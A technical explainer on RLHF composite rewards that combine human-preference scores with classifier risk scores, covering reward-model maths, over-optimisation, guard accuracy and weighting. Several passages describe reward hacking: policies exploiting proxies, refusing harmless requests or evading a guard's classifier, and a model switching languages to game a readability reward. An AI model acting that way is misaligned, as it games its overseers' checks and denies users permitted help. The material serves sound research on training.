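# Composite rewards in RLHF: combining human preference with automated risk scores

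## Why a preference reward is combined with a risk score

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model, called the policy, on people's judgements of its answers. People compare pairs of responses, and a second model, called the preference reward model, learns to predict which response they would choose. The reward model gives each response a score, h, and training pushes the policy towards responses with high scores.

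Since 2022, several developers have added a second, automatic score, called the risk score. To produce it, a classifier or similar scorer estimates the probability p that the response is harmful. Training can only increase one number at a time, so the developer combines h and p into a composite reward, for instance by subtracting a multiple of p from h.

### One training step

*Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) describes the three phases that RLHF usually has. First, developers fine-tune a pretrained model on good example answers. Second, that model writes pairs of answers to the same prompts, human labellers pick the better answer in each pair, and a reward model learns from their picks. The third phase is reinforcement learning, which repeats a single step many times.

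Each step starts with a batch of prompts. The policy generates one or more responses to each prompt, and the reward model gives each response a numerical score based on the prompt and response together. An algorithm then adjusts the policy's weights so that responses with better-than-expected scores become more probable and the others less probable. The next step uses the updated policy, which generates somewhat different responses. The scores are used in place of human judgments throughout this loop, and no person reviews the responses.

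The link between human picks and scores is the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952. It takes the probability that a person prefers response $y_1$ to response $y_2$, given prompt $x$, to be

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{h(x,y_1)}}{e^{h(x,y_1)} + e^{h(x,y_2)}} = \sigma\big(h(x,y_1) - h(x,y_2)\big),$$

where σ is the logistic function. Equal scores mean a coin flip, a lead of one point means 73%, and a lead of three points means 95%. To fit the reward model, developers minimise the average of $-\log \sigma(h_{\text{chosen}} - h_{\text{rejected}})$ over the labelled pairs. Only differences enter. Add ten points to every response to a given prompt and no prediction changes, so h carries information about which of two answers people like better and none about whether either is acceptable. This matters a good deal further on.

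The policy does not simply maximise h. The standard objective is expected reward minus a charge for moving away from the starting model $\pi_0$:

$$\max_{\pi} \; \mathbb{E}\,[h(x,y)] - \beta \, \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0).$$

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence is the average, over the responses that the policy writes, of the log of how much more probable the policy makes them than the starting model did. It is zero when the two models agree. Rafailov and colleagues give the reasons for the charge: the reward model is accurate only on text like the text it learned from, and without some restraint the policy may collapse onto a few high-scoring answers. The objective has an exact solution,

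$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)} \, \pi_0(y \mid x) \, \exp\big(h(x,y)/\beta\big),$$

with $Z(x)$ there only to make the probabilities sum to one. The best policy is the starting model, reweighted by the exponential of the reward over β.

At β = 0.1, that exponential raises a response's probability by a factor of $e^{10}$, about 22,000, relative to a response that scores one point lower. *Llama 2* (Touvron, Martin and colleagues, 2023) used β = 0.01 for the smaller versions of Meta's chat model and 0.005 for the larger ones. At those values, the exact solution would put nearly all its probability on the highest-scoring responses. The training runs lasted 200 to 400 iterations and presumably stopped well short of that solution, but they still moved the model toward it. The exponential also amplifies errors in the reward just as it amplifies real differences in quality.

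Most RLHF training uses one of two algorithms. One is proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which trains a second network, often about as large as the policy, to predict the reward that a response will earn. The update depends on the difference between the actual reward and this prediction. PPO also clips each update to limit how much the policy changes at once. In RLHF, it usually subtracts the KL penalty from the reward at each token.

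Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced, drops the predicting network. The policy writes a group of responses to the same prompt (64 in that work), and each response's reward $r_i$ becomes an advantage relative to its group:

$$\hat{A}_i = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r)}{\mathrm{std}(r)}.$$

If four responses to a prompt have rewards of 2, 1, 1 and 0, GRPO gives them advantages of +1.41, 0, 0 and −1.41. The advantages would be the same if the rewards were 102, 101, 101 and 100, or if every reward were ten times larger, because they depend only on how each reward compares with the others in the group. A risk score that is equal for all the responses to a prompt therefore has no influence on which of them GRPO reinforces, however high the risk is. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) notes that GRPO saves the memory that PPO's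 value network would take, and that developers often run GRPO with far more samples per prompt than PPO.

### Over-optimisation

The reward model approximates human preferences imperfectly, and beyond some point a higher score no longer means a better answer. Training past that point is called over-optimisation. Practitioners had often seen it, but measuring it properly would have required a huge number of human labels. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) avoided this by using a reward model with 6 billion parameters, the "gold" standard, in place of human labellers. It labelled 100,000 pairs of responses, which were used to train smaller proxy reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. The researchers then optimised against the proxies and measured how the gold score changed.

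The proxy score kept rising. The gold score rose with it at first, peaked, and fell. With $d = \sqrt{\mathrm{KL}}$ as the distance from the starting model, these curves fitted the gold score:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d\,(a - b\,d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(a - b \log d).$$

Best-of-n samples n responses and keeps the one with the highest proxy score. The constants a and b differ between best-of-n and reinforcement learning, and they depend on the reward model; a larger reward model has a smaller b, so the decline is gentler. Setting the slope to zero puts the peak at $d = a/2b$ for best-of-n and at $d = e^{a/b - 1}$ for reinforcement learning. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, and it still fit when they later ran n up to 60,000.

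Their explanation has two parts. Some of what the proxy rewards is noise, so selecting for a high proxy score increases the true reward, but by less than the score indicates. They attribute the actual decline in true reward mostly to the policy producing outputs unlike those the proxy was trained on. For example, if longer answers were always better in the training data, the proxy will keep rewarding length even after extra length stops helping.

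One result casts doubt on the KL penalty in the objective above. In their experiment, the penalty improved the gold score no more than stopping training earlier would have, though they warn that this could be sensitive to the settings. The gold standard was also a model, so the experiment doesn't measure the gap between what labellers pick and what they actually want.

The shape of the curve has held up better than the constants, which were fitted in 2022 to GPT-3-era models. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) extends the reinforcement-learning formula to methods that learn from comparisons without a separate reward model, using GPT-4's verdicts in place of a gold score. The formula fitted well, but a quadratic in d did about as well, which suggests that the rise and fall is better established than the exact equation. *Rubric Dropout* (2026)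 reports the same pattern when a grader scores answers against a rubric, or list of criteria. On a medical task, the gold score peaked at 31.2% near step 240 and then declined while the proxy climbed to 72%. On a science task, the gold score fell 22 points from its peak within 600 steps.

Depending on the proxy's errors, true reward may rise throughout training, fall at once, or fall and then recover, instead of rising and then falling. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) points out that a proxy equal to the true reward plus a constant gives every answer the wrong score but does no harm, because it still ranks them correctly. A score's average accuracy is therefore a poor guide to how well it will hold up in training, where the errors that matter are those on the answers that optimisation moves the model towards.

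More data gives less protection than one might hope. Gao and colleagues found no simple rule for the effect of the number of comparisons. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, propose that the achievable gain in true reward grows roughly as $\sqrt{\min\{\log M, K\}}$, where M is the number of comparisons and K the KL budget. They tested the dependence on M with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. This 500-fold increase raises $\sqrt{\log M}$ by a factor of only 1.4. For their smallest proxy with noiseless labels, the square-root-of-log curve explained 99.2% of the variance and a plain logarithm explained 99.0%, so the exact form is hard to determine there, but growth in proportion to M or its square root fits far worse. They have not yet tested the rule with human labels or while training a policy.

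*Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, reports that retraining the reward model on new feedback slows over-optimisation, with smaller gains each round. Touvron and colleagues gathered new comparisons weekly because a reward model's accuracy can drop quickly as the policy changes. They also used a second, more general reward model to check for divergence from human preferences, and had seen none by the time they published.

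### Why one preference model was not enough

One reason to split the reward in two is that a single preference label doesn't record how the rater weighed helpfulness against harm. *Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of someone asking how to become a serial killer. One response refuses and mentions the legal consequences, while the other gives a complete, well-organised answer. The second is more helpful and the first is safer, so a rater who has to give a single overall verdict must decide how much help is worth how much harm.

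Dai and colleagues labelled responses both with a single overall judgement and with separate questions about helpfulness and safety. Raters agreed 61.65% of the time on the overall judgement, 69.00% on helpfulness and 66.53% on safety. In spot checks, the researchers' approval of the labels fell from at least 90% with separate questions to below 80% with the single judgement. A policy trained on the single-judgement labels became notably more helpful, but its harmlessness improved much less than with their full method. The full method also uses a different training algorithm, which treats harm as a constraint, so the agreement figures are better evidence of the effect of separate questions, and they show a moderate improvement.

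Touvron and colleagues trained two reward models for Llama 2, one for helpfulness and one for safety, and measured how often each picked the response that human annotators had preferred:

| Test comparisons | Safety model | Helpfulness model |
|---|---|---|
| Safety, all pairs | 64.5% | 62.8% |
| Safety, one response "significantly better" | 94.3% | 89.9% |
| Helpfulness, all pairs | 56.2% | 63.2% |
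| Helpfulness, one response "significantly better" | 64.6% | 80.7% |

Each model did best on its own goal, but the gap was larger on helpfulness than on safety. The safety model, whose training mix was 90% harm-related, was not far above chance on helpfulness. The helpfulness model came within two points of the safety model on safety, perhaps because its own training mix included safety comparisons. The table does not compare one jointly trained model with two specialists, and Touvron and colleagues suggest only that the tension between the goals "may confuse the reward model". The tension is clear in their individual examples. An explanation of how Ponzi schemes work scored 0.98 for helpfulness and 0.21 for safety, while a refusal to help someone sell cars that don't run scored 0.20 and 0.95.

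A risk score is also useful because the Bradley–Terry formula depends only on the difference between two responses' scores, so a model trained on comparisons alone has no fixed score at which a response becomes acceptable. In 35% of Llama 2's safety comparisons, both responses were unsafe, yet the ranking loss raises the preferred response's score over the other's just as it would for two harmless answers. A probability of harm does have an absolute scale, but estimating it requires a different kind of label. Touvron and colleagues and Dai and colleagues both asked annotators to mark responses as safe or unsafe in addition to ranking them.

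Scoring preference and risk separately still leaves a trade-off between them, but developers can see and change it because it is written in a formula instead of being left to the raters' judgment.

In 2022 DeepMind trained Sparrow, a dialogue agent, with a model that estimated rule violations alongside its preference models. In 2023 OpenAI described rule-based reward models for GPT-4. That same year, Llama 2 switched between its two scores according to the prompt and the safety score, and Safe RLHF automatically adjusted the weight on harm during training. In 2024 OpenAI's Rule Based Rewards added graded rules to the preference score. In 2025 and 2026 developers began using the outputs of guard classifiers as rewards. These classifiers are models built to label prompts or responses as safe or unsafe.

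A risk score is also a proxy, usually a learned one, so it can fail when the policy is optimized against it, just as h can. The policy may exploit the score, lowering p without becoming usefully safer. Refusing harmless requests will often do this, as will giving harmful answers in a style that the classifier passes. The policy may also drift from what users want if the risk penalty outweighs the preference score and favours answers that people like less. Better classifiers would help with exploitation, but drift can happen even when every risk score is correct, because it depends on how the formula weights risk against preference.

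## How the risk score is made and how it errs

A risk score can come from a safety reward model, a cost model, a rule-violation model, a guard classifier or a general language model acting as a judge. Each takes a prompt and a response as input, but they differ in what they output and in how much labelling people still do.

### Scores learned from human comparisons

Llama 2's safety reward model is the closest of these to an ordinary preference model. Meta started from a checkpoint of the chat model itself and replaced the layer that predicts the next token with one that outputs a single number. Annotators wrote prompts, with instructions to concentrate on adversarial ones, and picked the better of two responses under safety guidelines. They also recorded how much better it was on a four-point scale, and the training loss used this rating as a margin m:

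$$-\log \sigma\big(h_{\text{chosen}} - h_{\text{rejected}} - m\big).$$

A clearly safer response must outscore the alternative by more than a slightly safer one must before the loss becomes small. The logistic function σ turns the model's output into a safety score between 0 and 1, and the risk score p is one minus the safety score.

People did nearly all the labelling. Meta collected over a million comparisons for its two reward models and added Anthropic's public harmlessness comparisons to the safety data. It left out any pair where the annotator had preferred an unsafe response to a safe one, because it assumed people would also find the safer response better.

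The cost model in Safe RLHF also learns the boundary between safe and unsafe responses, which comparisons alone do not determine. Dai and colleagues had crowdworkers check each response against 14 categories of harm and label it safe only if it posed no risk in any of them. The crowdworkers then ranked pairs of responses twice, once for helpfulness and once for harmlessness. They agreed more often on these separate rankings than on a single overall one, but about a third of the safety judgements still conflicted.

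Let $y_a$ be the more harmful response in a pair and $y_b$ the less harmful one, and let s be +1 for a response labelled harmful and −1 for one labelled harmless. The cost model C minimises

$$\mathcal{L}_C = -\mathbb{E}\big[\log \sigma\big(C(x,y_a) - C(x,y_b)\big)\big] - \mathbb{E}\big[\log \sigma\big(s_a\, C(x,y_a)\big) + \log \sigma\big(s_b\, C(x,y_b)\big)\big].$$

The first expectation is the usual comparison loss, except that the more harmful response gets the higher cost. The second treats each response separately, pushing its cost above zero if it is harmful and below zero if it is harmless.

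Both parts follow from the Bradley–Terry model. Dai and colleagues imagine a virtual response $y_0$ that lies exactly on the boundary between safe and unsafe and has a cost of zero. The probability that a real response y ranks as more harmful than $y_0$ is then

$$\sigma\big(C(x,y) - C(x,y_0)\big) = \sigma\big(C(x,y)\big).$$

Labelling $y$ unsafe amounts to ranking it above $y_0$ in cost, and labelling it safe amounts to ranking it below. The formula uses only the cost of $y_0$, so nobody has to specify its text.

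The labels make the loss depend on the costs themselves, not just the gap between them. If two unsafe responses have costs of 3 and 1, the comparison contributes 0.13 to the loss and the labels contribute 0.36. Subtracting four from both costs leaves the gap unchanged, so the comparison still contributes 0.13, but the labels now contribute 4.36.

The logistic function of the cost lies between 0 and 1 and can serve as p. It needn't be an accurate probability of harm, because the comparison term also spreads out the costs of responses that have the same label. That spread seems to help training. In a single experiment on a 7-billion-parameter model, Dai and colleagues used the raw output of a plain safety classifier as the cost instead, and the policy's harmlessness improved much less, according to GPT-4's comparisons. A likely reason is that a classifier trained only on safe/unsafe labels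 doesn't learn to separate mildly harmful answers from very harmful ones, so the policy gets little reward for making an answer somewhat less harmful.

### Rules, guards and general judges

*Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements* (Glaese, McAleese et al., 2022) divided good behaviour for Sparrow, DeepMind's dialogue agent, into 23 rules, such as bans on threatening statements and financial advice. Each participant received one rule, tried to lead the agent into breaking it, and then marked whether it had.

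The rule model takes a dialogue and the text of one rule, and outputs the probability that the agent broke that rule anywhere in the dialogue. It is a 70-billion-parameter language model that DeepMind fine-tuned to answer yes or no. Because the rule is part of the input, a single model works for all the rules.

Specific rules made the human labels more consistent. When two raters judged the same dialogues, their agreement was 0.53 on whether the agent had broken any specific harm rule and 0.37 on whether it had broken one general rule against harmful statements (Krippendorff's alpha, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). The classifier that took rules as input also detected violations better than a general safety classifier, with an AUC of 0.85 against 0.77. (AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen violation scores higher than a randomly chosen clean dialogue.) The rules may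 not account for the whole gap, because the test set had only about 160 dialogues and the general classifier had a different kind of output layer. The specific rules also missed some harms, which participants found in at least 19 of the 566 dialogues that targeted the general rule.

To combine the scores for training, Glaese and colleagues took q, the average over the rules of the probability that the agent had followed each one. They normalised q and the preference score h separately and added them:

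$$R = \frac{h - \mu_h}{s_h} + \frac{q - \mu_q}{s_q},$$

where μ and s are running means and standard deviations. Programmed terms for valid and concise responses completed the reward.

The normalisation acts as a weight on risk, although there is no explicit one here. As violations become rarer, q will usually vary less, and dividing by a smaller standard deviation, $s_q$, increases the penalty for each remaining violation. One certain violation among 23 rules lowers q by about 0.04. If $s_q$ is 0.10, that is equivalent to a drop of 0.4 standard deviations in preference, and if $s_q$ shrinks to 0.02, it is equivalent to a drop of 2.

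Training on the preference score alone made Sparrow's answers more popular but made it break rules more often under attack. Adding either the rule score or adversarial prompts reduced the violations, and adding both worked best.

Sparrow could also write eight candidate answers and show the user the best one. Glaese and colleagues scored each answer by multiplying its preference score, rescaled to lie between 0 and 1, by the geometric mean of the probabilities that it followed each rule. A single likely violation lowers a geometric mean more than an ordinary mean. If an answer is certain to have followed 22 rules but has only a 1% chance of having followed the last, the ordinary mean is 0.96 and the geometric mean is 0.82. With both training and this selection step, participants got Sparrow to break the rule they were targeting in 8% of conversations.

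The improvement did not extend to the rules on stereotypes, insults, microaggressions, medical advice and legal advice. One suspected cause is that the researchers collected less data on these rules to protect the raters' well-being. Limiting data for this reason will tend to make a rule model weakest on the harms that people least want to read and label.

A developer can avoid collecting labels by using a guard classifier that someone else has trained. Alibaba's Qwen team describes one in its *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025). The guard takes instructions, a written safety policy and the conversation as input. It returns a short text that gives a verdict of safe, controversial or unsafe, a category of harm and, for responses, whether the response is a refusal. A developer can turn the verdict into 0 or 1, or use the probability that the guard assigns to the word "unsafe" as p.

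The Qwen team trained the guard on 1.19 million samples, many of them synthetic. Language models wrote prompts for every category, some in pairs such as "How to make a bomb" and "How to make a cake", so that the guard wouldn't learn to flag the word "make". Safety-tuned models rarely write harmful answers, so the team used base models, which lack that tuning. Several Qwen models then voted on the labels. People helped set the policy, labelled some of the data and provided a small reference set for checking the automatic votes.

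A general language model can judge a response given only a written question about it. Li, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Data-adaptive Safety Rules for Training Reward Models*, used such a judge in place of people for almost all of the labelling. GPT-4 wrote 400 safety rules, with published lists of harms and principles as examples, and an algorithm kept the 100 that overlapped least. For each pair of responses, a small model picked the five rules that seemed most relevant and most likely to separate them. Llama 3 70B rated both responses from 0 to 1 on each of these rules, and the response with the higher average was labelled as preferred. The researchers then fine-tuned an existing 8-billion-parameter reward model on 1,000 of these comparisons. OpenAI's Rule Based Rewards use a judge more directly, by putting its grades into the policy's reward.

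RewardBench tests whether reward models score the right response higher. The new reward model scored 95.1 on its safety section, the best on the leaderboard in January 2025, while the model it started from scored 92.7. All of the gain came on prompts that a model should refuse. On 250 prompts that contain alarming words but deserve an answer, accuracy fell from 96.4% to 93.2%. The pattern was similar when the judge relabelled 5,000 of Anthropic's human comparisons. The overall score was higher with the judge's labels than with the human ones (93.7 against 91.2), but accuracy on the prompts that deserve an answer was lower (89.6% against 94.0%). The judge apparently leans towards refusal, but this doesn't show in the overall score because about two-thirds of the test items favour a refusal.

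### Precision, recall and calibration

A scorer can flag a harmless response or pass a harmful one. For Llama 2, Meta set a safety score threshold of 0.15 as part of its rule for switching between the two rewards. On Meta's safety test set, flagging every response below that threshold gave a precision of 0.89 and a recall of 0.55, meaning that 89% of the flagged responses were unsafe and 45% of the unsafe responses were not flagged.

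Meta labeled both responses unsafe in 35% of its safety pairs and only one unsafe in 18%, so about 44% of the responses were unsafe. If the test set had the same mix, 1,000 responses would include about 440 unsafe ones. The threshold would catch about 242 of these and miss 198, and it would wrongly flag about 30 of the 560 safe responses. A higher threshold would catch more unsafe responses but also flag more safe ones.

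Precision also depends on how common harm is. Suppose training improves the policy until only 50 responses in 1,000 are unsafe, while the scorer still catches 55% of those and flags 5% of the safe ones. It would then flag about 28 unsafe responses and 51 safe ones, for a precision of 35%. Most of its penalties would fall on harmless answers, even though the scorer and threshold had not changed.

A scorer is well calibrated if its scores are accurate as probabilities, so that about 30% of the responses with p = 0.3 are harmful. Llama 2's threshold looks reasonable by this standard. Responses with a safety score below 0.15 should be unsafe at least 85% of the time, and 89% of them were. But a calibrated scorer can still be useless. One that gave p = 0.44 to every response in Meta's data would be perfectly calibrated but couldn't separate harmful responses from safe ones.

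Which of these properties matters most depends on the reward formula. If the formula only checks whether p crosses a threshold, precision and recall at that threshold matter most. If it multiplies p by a weight, poor calibration changes the size of the penalty. For example, if a scorer gives 0.9 to responses that are harmful half the time, the penalty is almost twice what the developer intended.

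### Disagreement over what counts as unsafe

Guard developers usually report F1, the harmonic mean of precision P and recall R, which is $2PR/(P+R)$. Llama 2's threshold has a precision of 89% and a recall of 55%, which gives an F1 of 0.68. A scorer with those two values swapped would have the same F1 but would behave very differently in training, because it would catch 89% of the harm and be wrong in 45% of its flags. Precision, recall and F1 are also calculated as if the test labels were correct, but datasets and guards differ on what counts as unsafe.

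Qwen3Guard's "Controversial" label is an attempt to deal with the disagreement. The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* explains that the Qwen team split its training data into two halves. It trained models on each half with different proportions of safe and unsafe examples, so that some tended to flag borderline content and others tended to pass it. Each half's models then labelled the other half, and any sample on which they conflicted became Controversial. The label therefore marks content near the guard's decision boundary. People may well disagree about much of that content, but the method doesn't measure whether they do.

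A developer can run the guard in strict mode, which treats controversial content as unsafe, or in loose mode, which treats it as safe. On prompts from OpenAI's moderation dataset, the 4-billion-parameter guard had an F1 of 67.9 in strict mode and 80.2 in loose mode before a last round of label cleaning. On prompts from another dataset, Aegis, it scored 90.9 in strict mode and 75.3 in loose mode. The guard gave the same verdicts in both modes, and only the way the developers counted the controversial ones changed. Loose mode scored higher on OpenAI's dataset and strict mode on Aegis because OpenAI's labels are more permissive.

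The final version and three other guards show similar swings. The numbers are F1 scores:

| Guard | OpenAI moderation (prompts) | Aegis (prompts) | SafeRLHF (responses) | XSTest (responses) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3, 8B | 79.5 | 71.5 | 45.2 | 89.8 |
| WildGuard, 7B | 72.1 | 89.4 | 64.2 | 94.7 |
| ShieldGemma, 9B | 82.1 | 70.3 | 44.2 | 86.3 |
| Qwen3Guard, 4B, strict | 68.3 | 90.8 | 69.8 | 92.7 |
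| Qwen3Guard, 4B, loose | 80.7 | 76.3 | 64.5 | 92.4 |

ShieldGemma scores best in the table on OpenAI's prompts and worst on Aegis, while strict Qwen3Guard does the reverse. Which is more accurate depends on the safety policy they are judged against. For composite rewards, the response columns matter more because the risk score usually applies to what the trained model writes. The Qwen team found less inconsistency on responses than on prompts. Even so, Llama Guard 3 scores 89.8 on XSTest and 45.2 on SafeRLHF, and some of that drop may be due to harder examples as well as a different definition of harm.

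A developer who puts a guard into the reward also puts in the guard's definition of harm. If the guard treats medical dosages or political satire as unsafe and the developer doesn't, the policy will learn to avoid them anyway, and a test that uses the guard's own labels won't reveal the problem.

### Why test accuracy does not carry over to training

The policy's responses change with every update, unlike those in a fixed test set. The scorer influences these changes because training makes the responses it flags less likely.

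Training against a risk scorer can lower its recall, the share of harmful responses it catches, even if the scorer stays the same. For example, if a scorer catches 55 of every 100 harmful responses, and training makes the kinds it catches ten times rarer without changing how often the others occur, the policy will write 45 harmful responses that the scorer misses for every 5.5 it catches. Recall on the policy's outputs falls from 55% to about 11%, even though total harm has roughly halved. If the preference model also gives high scores to the missed responses, training will make them more common, and total harm could end up higher than at the start.

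The policy may also produce kinds of harmful responses that the test did not include. Base models, which had never been trained against a guard, wrote many of the unsafe examples in Qwen3Guard's training data. A policy trained against a guard for hundreds of steps may write harmful text in quite a different style.

Results from the cost models in Safe RLHF are consistent with this, though they don't prove it. Dai and colleagues ran three rounds of training and built a new cost model for each. The first model correctly classified 95.62% of its test responses as safe or unsafe, the second 84.54% and the third 85.88%. The task probably got harder, because the later responses came from policies that had already had safety training, and the prompts from the second round on included attacks that researchers had devised. The drop doesn't show that one scorer got worse, since each round had a different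 model and different test data. Accuracy at ranking two responses by harm stayed between 74% and 76%.

A high test score doesn't guarantee a large improvement in the policy either. Li and colleagues trained two small Llama models with PPO, using their own reward model, which ranked first on the RewardBench safety leaderboard at the time. Scores on SafetyBench rose from 54.2 to 56.8 for the 1-billion-parameter model and from 76.7 to 77.4 for the 3-billion one. But SafetyBench consists of multiple-choice questions, so it could miss changes in the answers the models write.

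Measuring how well a scorer performs during training requires labeling fresh outputs from the policy. An easier substitute is to score those outputs with a reference judge, a separate classifier that isn't used in the reward. When the Qwen team trained a policy against Qwen3Guard, it measured safety with WildGuard and a larger Qwen model instead, because the policy might have learned to exploit Qwen3Guard. A separate judge can still miss some of the same harmful responses. The judge in *Jev-as-a-Reward* (2026) passed 30 of 267 harmful test responses with high confidence, and Llama Guard 3 and WildGuard each missed about half of those 30.

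Reference judges also give different safety ratings to the same model. Before any of this training, WildGuard rated 64.7% of the policy's responses safe in its non-reasoning mode, and the larger Qwen model rated 47.5% safe. Because these ratings differ by 17 points, comparing one judge's ratings before and after training is more informative than looking at either judge's rating of the finished model alone.

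## Adding the scores with a weight

The simplest composite reward subtracts a fixed multiple of the risk score from the preference score:

$$r = h - \nu p.$$

The weight ν is the number of preference points that a response loses when its estimated probability of harm goes from 0 to 1. At ν = 8, an extra 0.1 of risk lowers the reward by 0.8 points, and a certainly harmful response needs an 8-point lead in preference score to earn the same reward as a certainly harmless one. Under the Bradley–Terry model, a lead of that size means odds of about 3,000 to 1 that a rater prefers the response. Writing the reward as h + ν(1 − p) instead of h − νp adds ν to every response's reward and does not affect training.

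If p is well calibrated, νp is the average penalty when every harmful response loses ν points. Ten responses with p = 0.1 therefore lose as many points in total as one that is certainly harmful. A mild insult also loses as many points as instructions for making a poison if the classifier gives both the same p, because p measures the probability of harm and not its severity.

### What a fixed weight can select

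Suppose a user asks which cleaning products are dangerous to mix, and the policy can respond in three ways. The scores here are invented.

| Response | h | p | r at ν = 2 | r at ν = 8 | r at ν = 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full answer, with steps for making a toxic gas | 8 | 0.90 | 6.2 | 0.8 | −19.0 |
| Partial answer, listing products to keep apart | 5 | 0.20 | 4.6 | 3.4 | −1.0 |
| Refusal | 1 | 0.02 | 1.0 | 0.8 | 0.4 |

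The harmful answer leads the partial one by 3 points and carries 0.7 more risk, so it scores highest while ν is below 3/0.7, or about 4.3. The refusal scores highest once ν exceeds 4/0.18, or about 22. The partial answer scores highest between those values, so the developer has plenty of room for error in setting ν.

Now suppose the classifier wrongly gives the partial answer p = 0.6, perhaps because the answer names the chemicals. The partial answer then outscores the harmful answer only when ν is above 10, and outscores the refusal only when ν is below 6.9, so it never scores highest at any weight. As the developer raises ν, the highest-scoring response switches directly from the harmful answer to the refusal at about ν = 8.

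Plotting the responses with p on the horizontal axis and h on the vertical one shows why. For a fixed ν, responses with equal scores lie on a line with slope ν, and the winner is the response on the highest such line. The partial answer can win only if it lies above the straight line from the refusal to the harmful answer. At h = 5 that line passes through p = 0.52, so the partial answer can win at p = 0.2 but not at p = 0.6. In general, a weighted sum can select only points on the boundary of the convex hull, the smallest region without dents that contains all the points.

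This can happen even when the scores are right, since an accurately scored compromise can also fall inside the hull. If the policy writes the harmful answer 57% of the time and refuses otherwise, its average h is 5 and its average p is 0.52, which by the formula's standard beats the partial answer at p = 0.6. Users would presumably rather have the partial answer every time.

*ParetoHqD* (2025) makes the same objection to weighted sums in language-model alignment. If the best available trade-offs form a front that bends inward, only its two ends can have the highest weighted score. Such fronts may arise when developers align a model to several goals, though how often is less clear. In an experiment on reducing bias, *Metanetworks as Regulatory Operators* (2025) compared a weighted sum with a search method that can reach inward-bending parts of a front. The two methods found similar fronts,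 but the weighted sum required trying many more settings.

The KL penalty makes the jump more gradual by keeping the policy from putting all its probability on the response with the highest reward. With ν = 8 and p = 0.6, the partial answer has a reward of 0.2. If the starting model writes the three responses equally often, the exact solution with β = 1 gives the harmful answer 39%, the partial answer 21% and the refusal 40%. With β = 0.1, the partial answer falls to 0.1%. The partial answer stays likely if the starting model already writes it most of the time, but only if the penalty is strong. From an initial 90%, it ends up at 83% with β = 1 and at 2% with β = 0.1.

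Developers who change ν can also change the strength of this penalty without meaning to. *MetaAligner* (2024) writes the training objective with weights that sum to one, which amounts to dividing h − νp by 1 + ν. This division has the same effect as multiplying β by 1 + ν. At ν = 8, a β of 0.1 then restrains the policy as much as a β of 0.9 would without the division.

### Why the nominal weight says little

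The effect of a given ν depends on the spread of the two scores. A risk score lies between 0 and 1, but preference scores have no natural zero and no fixed unit. A point of h is supposed to be a unit of log-odds, but the gap between two answers' scores depends on how consistent the reward model's labellers were and how long it trained. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) goes further and treats only the ranking as trustworthy, since a gap of 0.6 points might reflect a real difference in quality for some responses and no difference for others.

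Suppose that among the responses to one prompt h has a standard deviation of 2.0 and p has one of 0.06, and that ν = 1. If the two scores are uncorrelated, their variances add:

$$\frac{(\nu s_p)^2}{s_h^2 + (\nu s_p)^2} = \frac{0.0036}{4.0036} \approx 0.1\%.$$

The risk score accounts for about a thousandth of the variation in the reward, although the formula seems to weight both scores equally. Their contributions would be equal at ν = 33.

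*MO-GRPO* (Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues, 2025) derives the effect of this imbalance in GRPO. When the rewards are uncorrelated and the group is very large, the correlation between one reward and the advantage computed from their sum is that reward's standard deviation divided by the standard deviation of the sum. In the example, this correlation is 0.03 for risk and above 0.999 for preference, so the policy would learn almost nothing from the guard.

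They also saw the effect when they trained small language models with rewards for translating English accurately into Chinese and for writing readable text. The readability score varied more, and a Llama model trained with ordinary GRPO learned to raise it by writing in languages other than Chinese. The share of its outputs in another language rose from 14.7% before training to 68.7% after. A policy could similarly learn to raise the preference score and neglect the guard's score when the guard's scores vary less.

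Equal variance isn't obviously the right target, though. At ν = 33, risk accounts for half the variance on a prompt where p barely varies, and 98% on a dangerous prompt, where p might have a standard deviation of 0.4. A developer arguably wants this, because risk should dominate when the responses differ a lot in risk and matter little otherwise.

### Putting the scores on a common scale

The usual first remedy is whitening, which subtracts a mean from each score and divides by a standard deviation. Sparrow's training used running averages for these statistics. A developer can also estimate them once, on a fixed set of responses. When Ichihara and colleagues did this with their translation rewards, the model stopped exploiting the readability reward and performed almost as well as it did with their own method. They concluded that a reasonable scale matters more than the exact way of reaching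 it, but warned that fixed statistics can make learning unstable when domains differ. However, fixed statistics preserve the difference between a prompt where p varies by 0.4 and one where it varies by 0.06.

**Normalising within each group.** MO-GRPO and the later GDPO remove that difference. Both compute a separate advantage for each reward within the group of responses to a prompt, and add the advantages afterwards:

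$$A_j = w_h \frac{h_j - \mathrm{mean}(h)}{\mathrm{std}(h)} - w_p \frac{p_j - \mathrm{mean}(p)}{\mathrm{std}(p)}.$$

MO-GRPO sets both weights to 1. If the two rewards are uncorrelated, each then has a correlation of 0.71 with the advantage, whatever its original scale. In the Chinese translation test, this cut the share of outputs in other languages to 5.6%. Ordinary GRPO with a direct penalty for writing in the wrong language cut it to 1.2%, so fixing a faulty reward can help more than rebalancing it.

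*GDPO* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2026) addresses a different problem. Ordinary GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the summed rewards, so if one of two responses satisfies neither of two yes/no rewards, the other gets the same advantage whether it satisfies one or both. GDPO normalises each reward separately, which makes the advantage for satisfying both twice as large as for satisfying one. It then applies the weights and rescales the advantages across the whole batch. Over five runs on a tool-calling task with a 1.5-billion-parameter model, GDPO raised average accuracy from 30.2% to 32.8% and correct formatting from 76.3% to 80.7%. When GRPO was run without dividing by the standard deviation, the model never learned the format.

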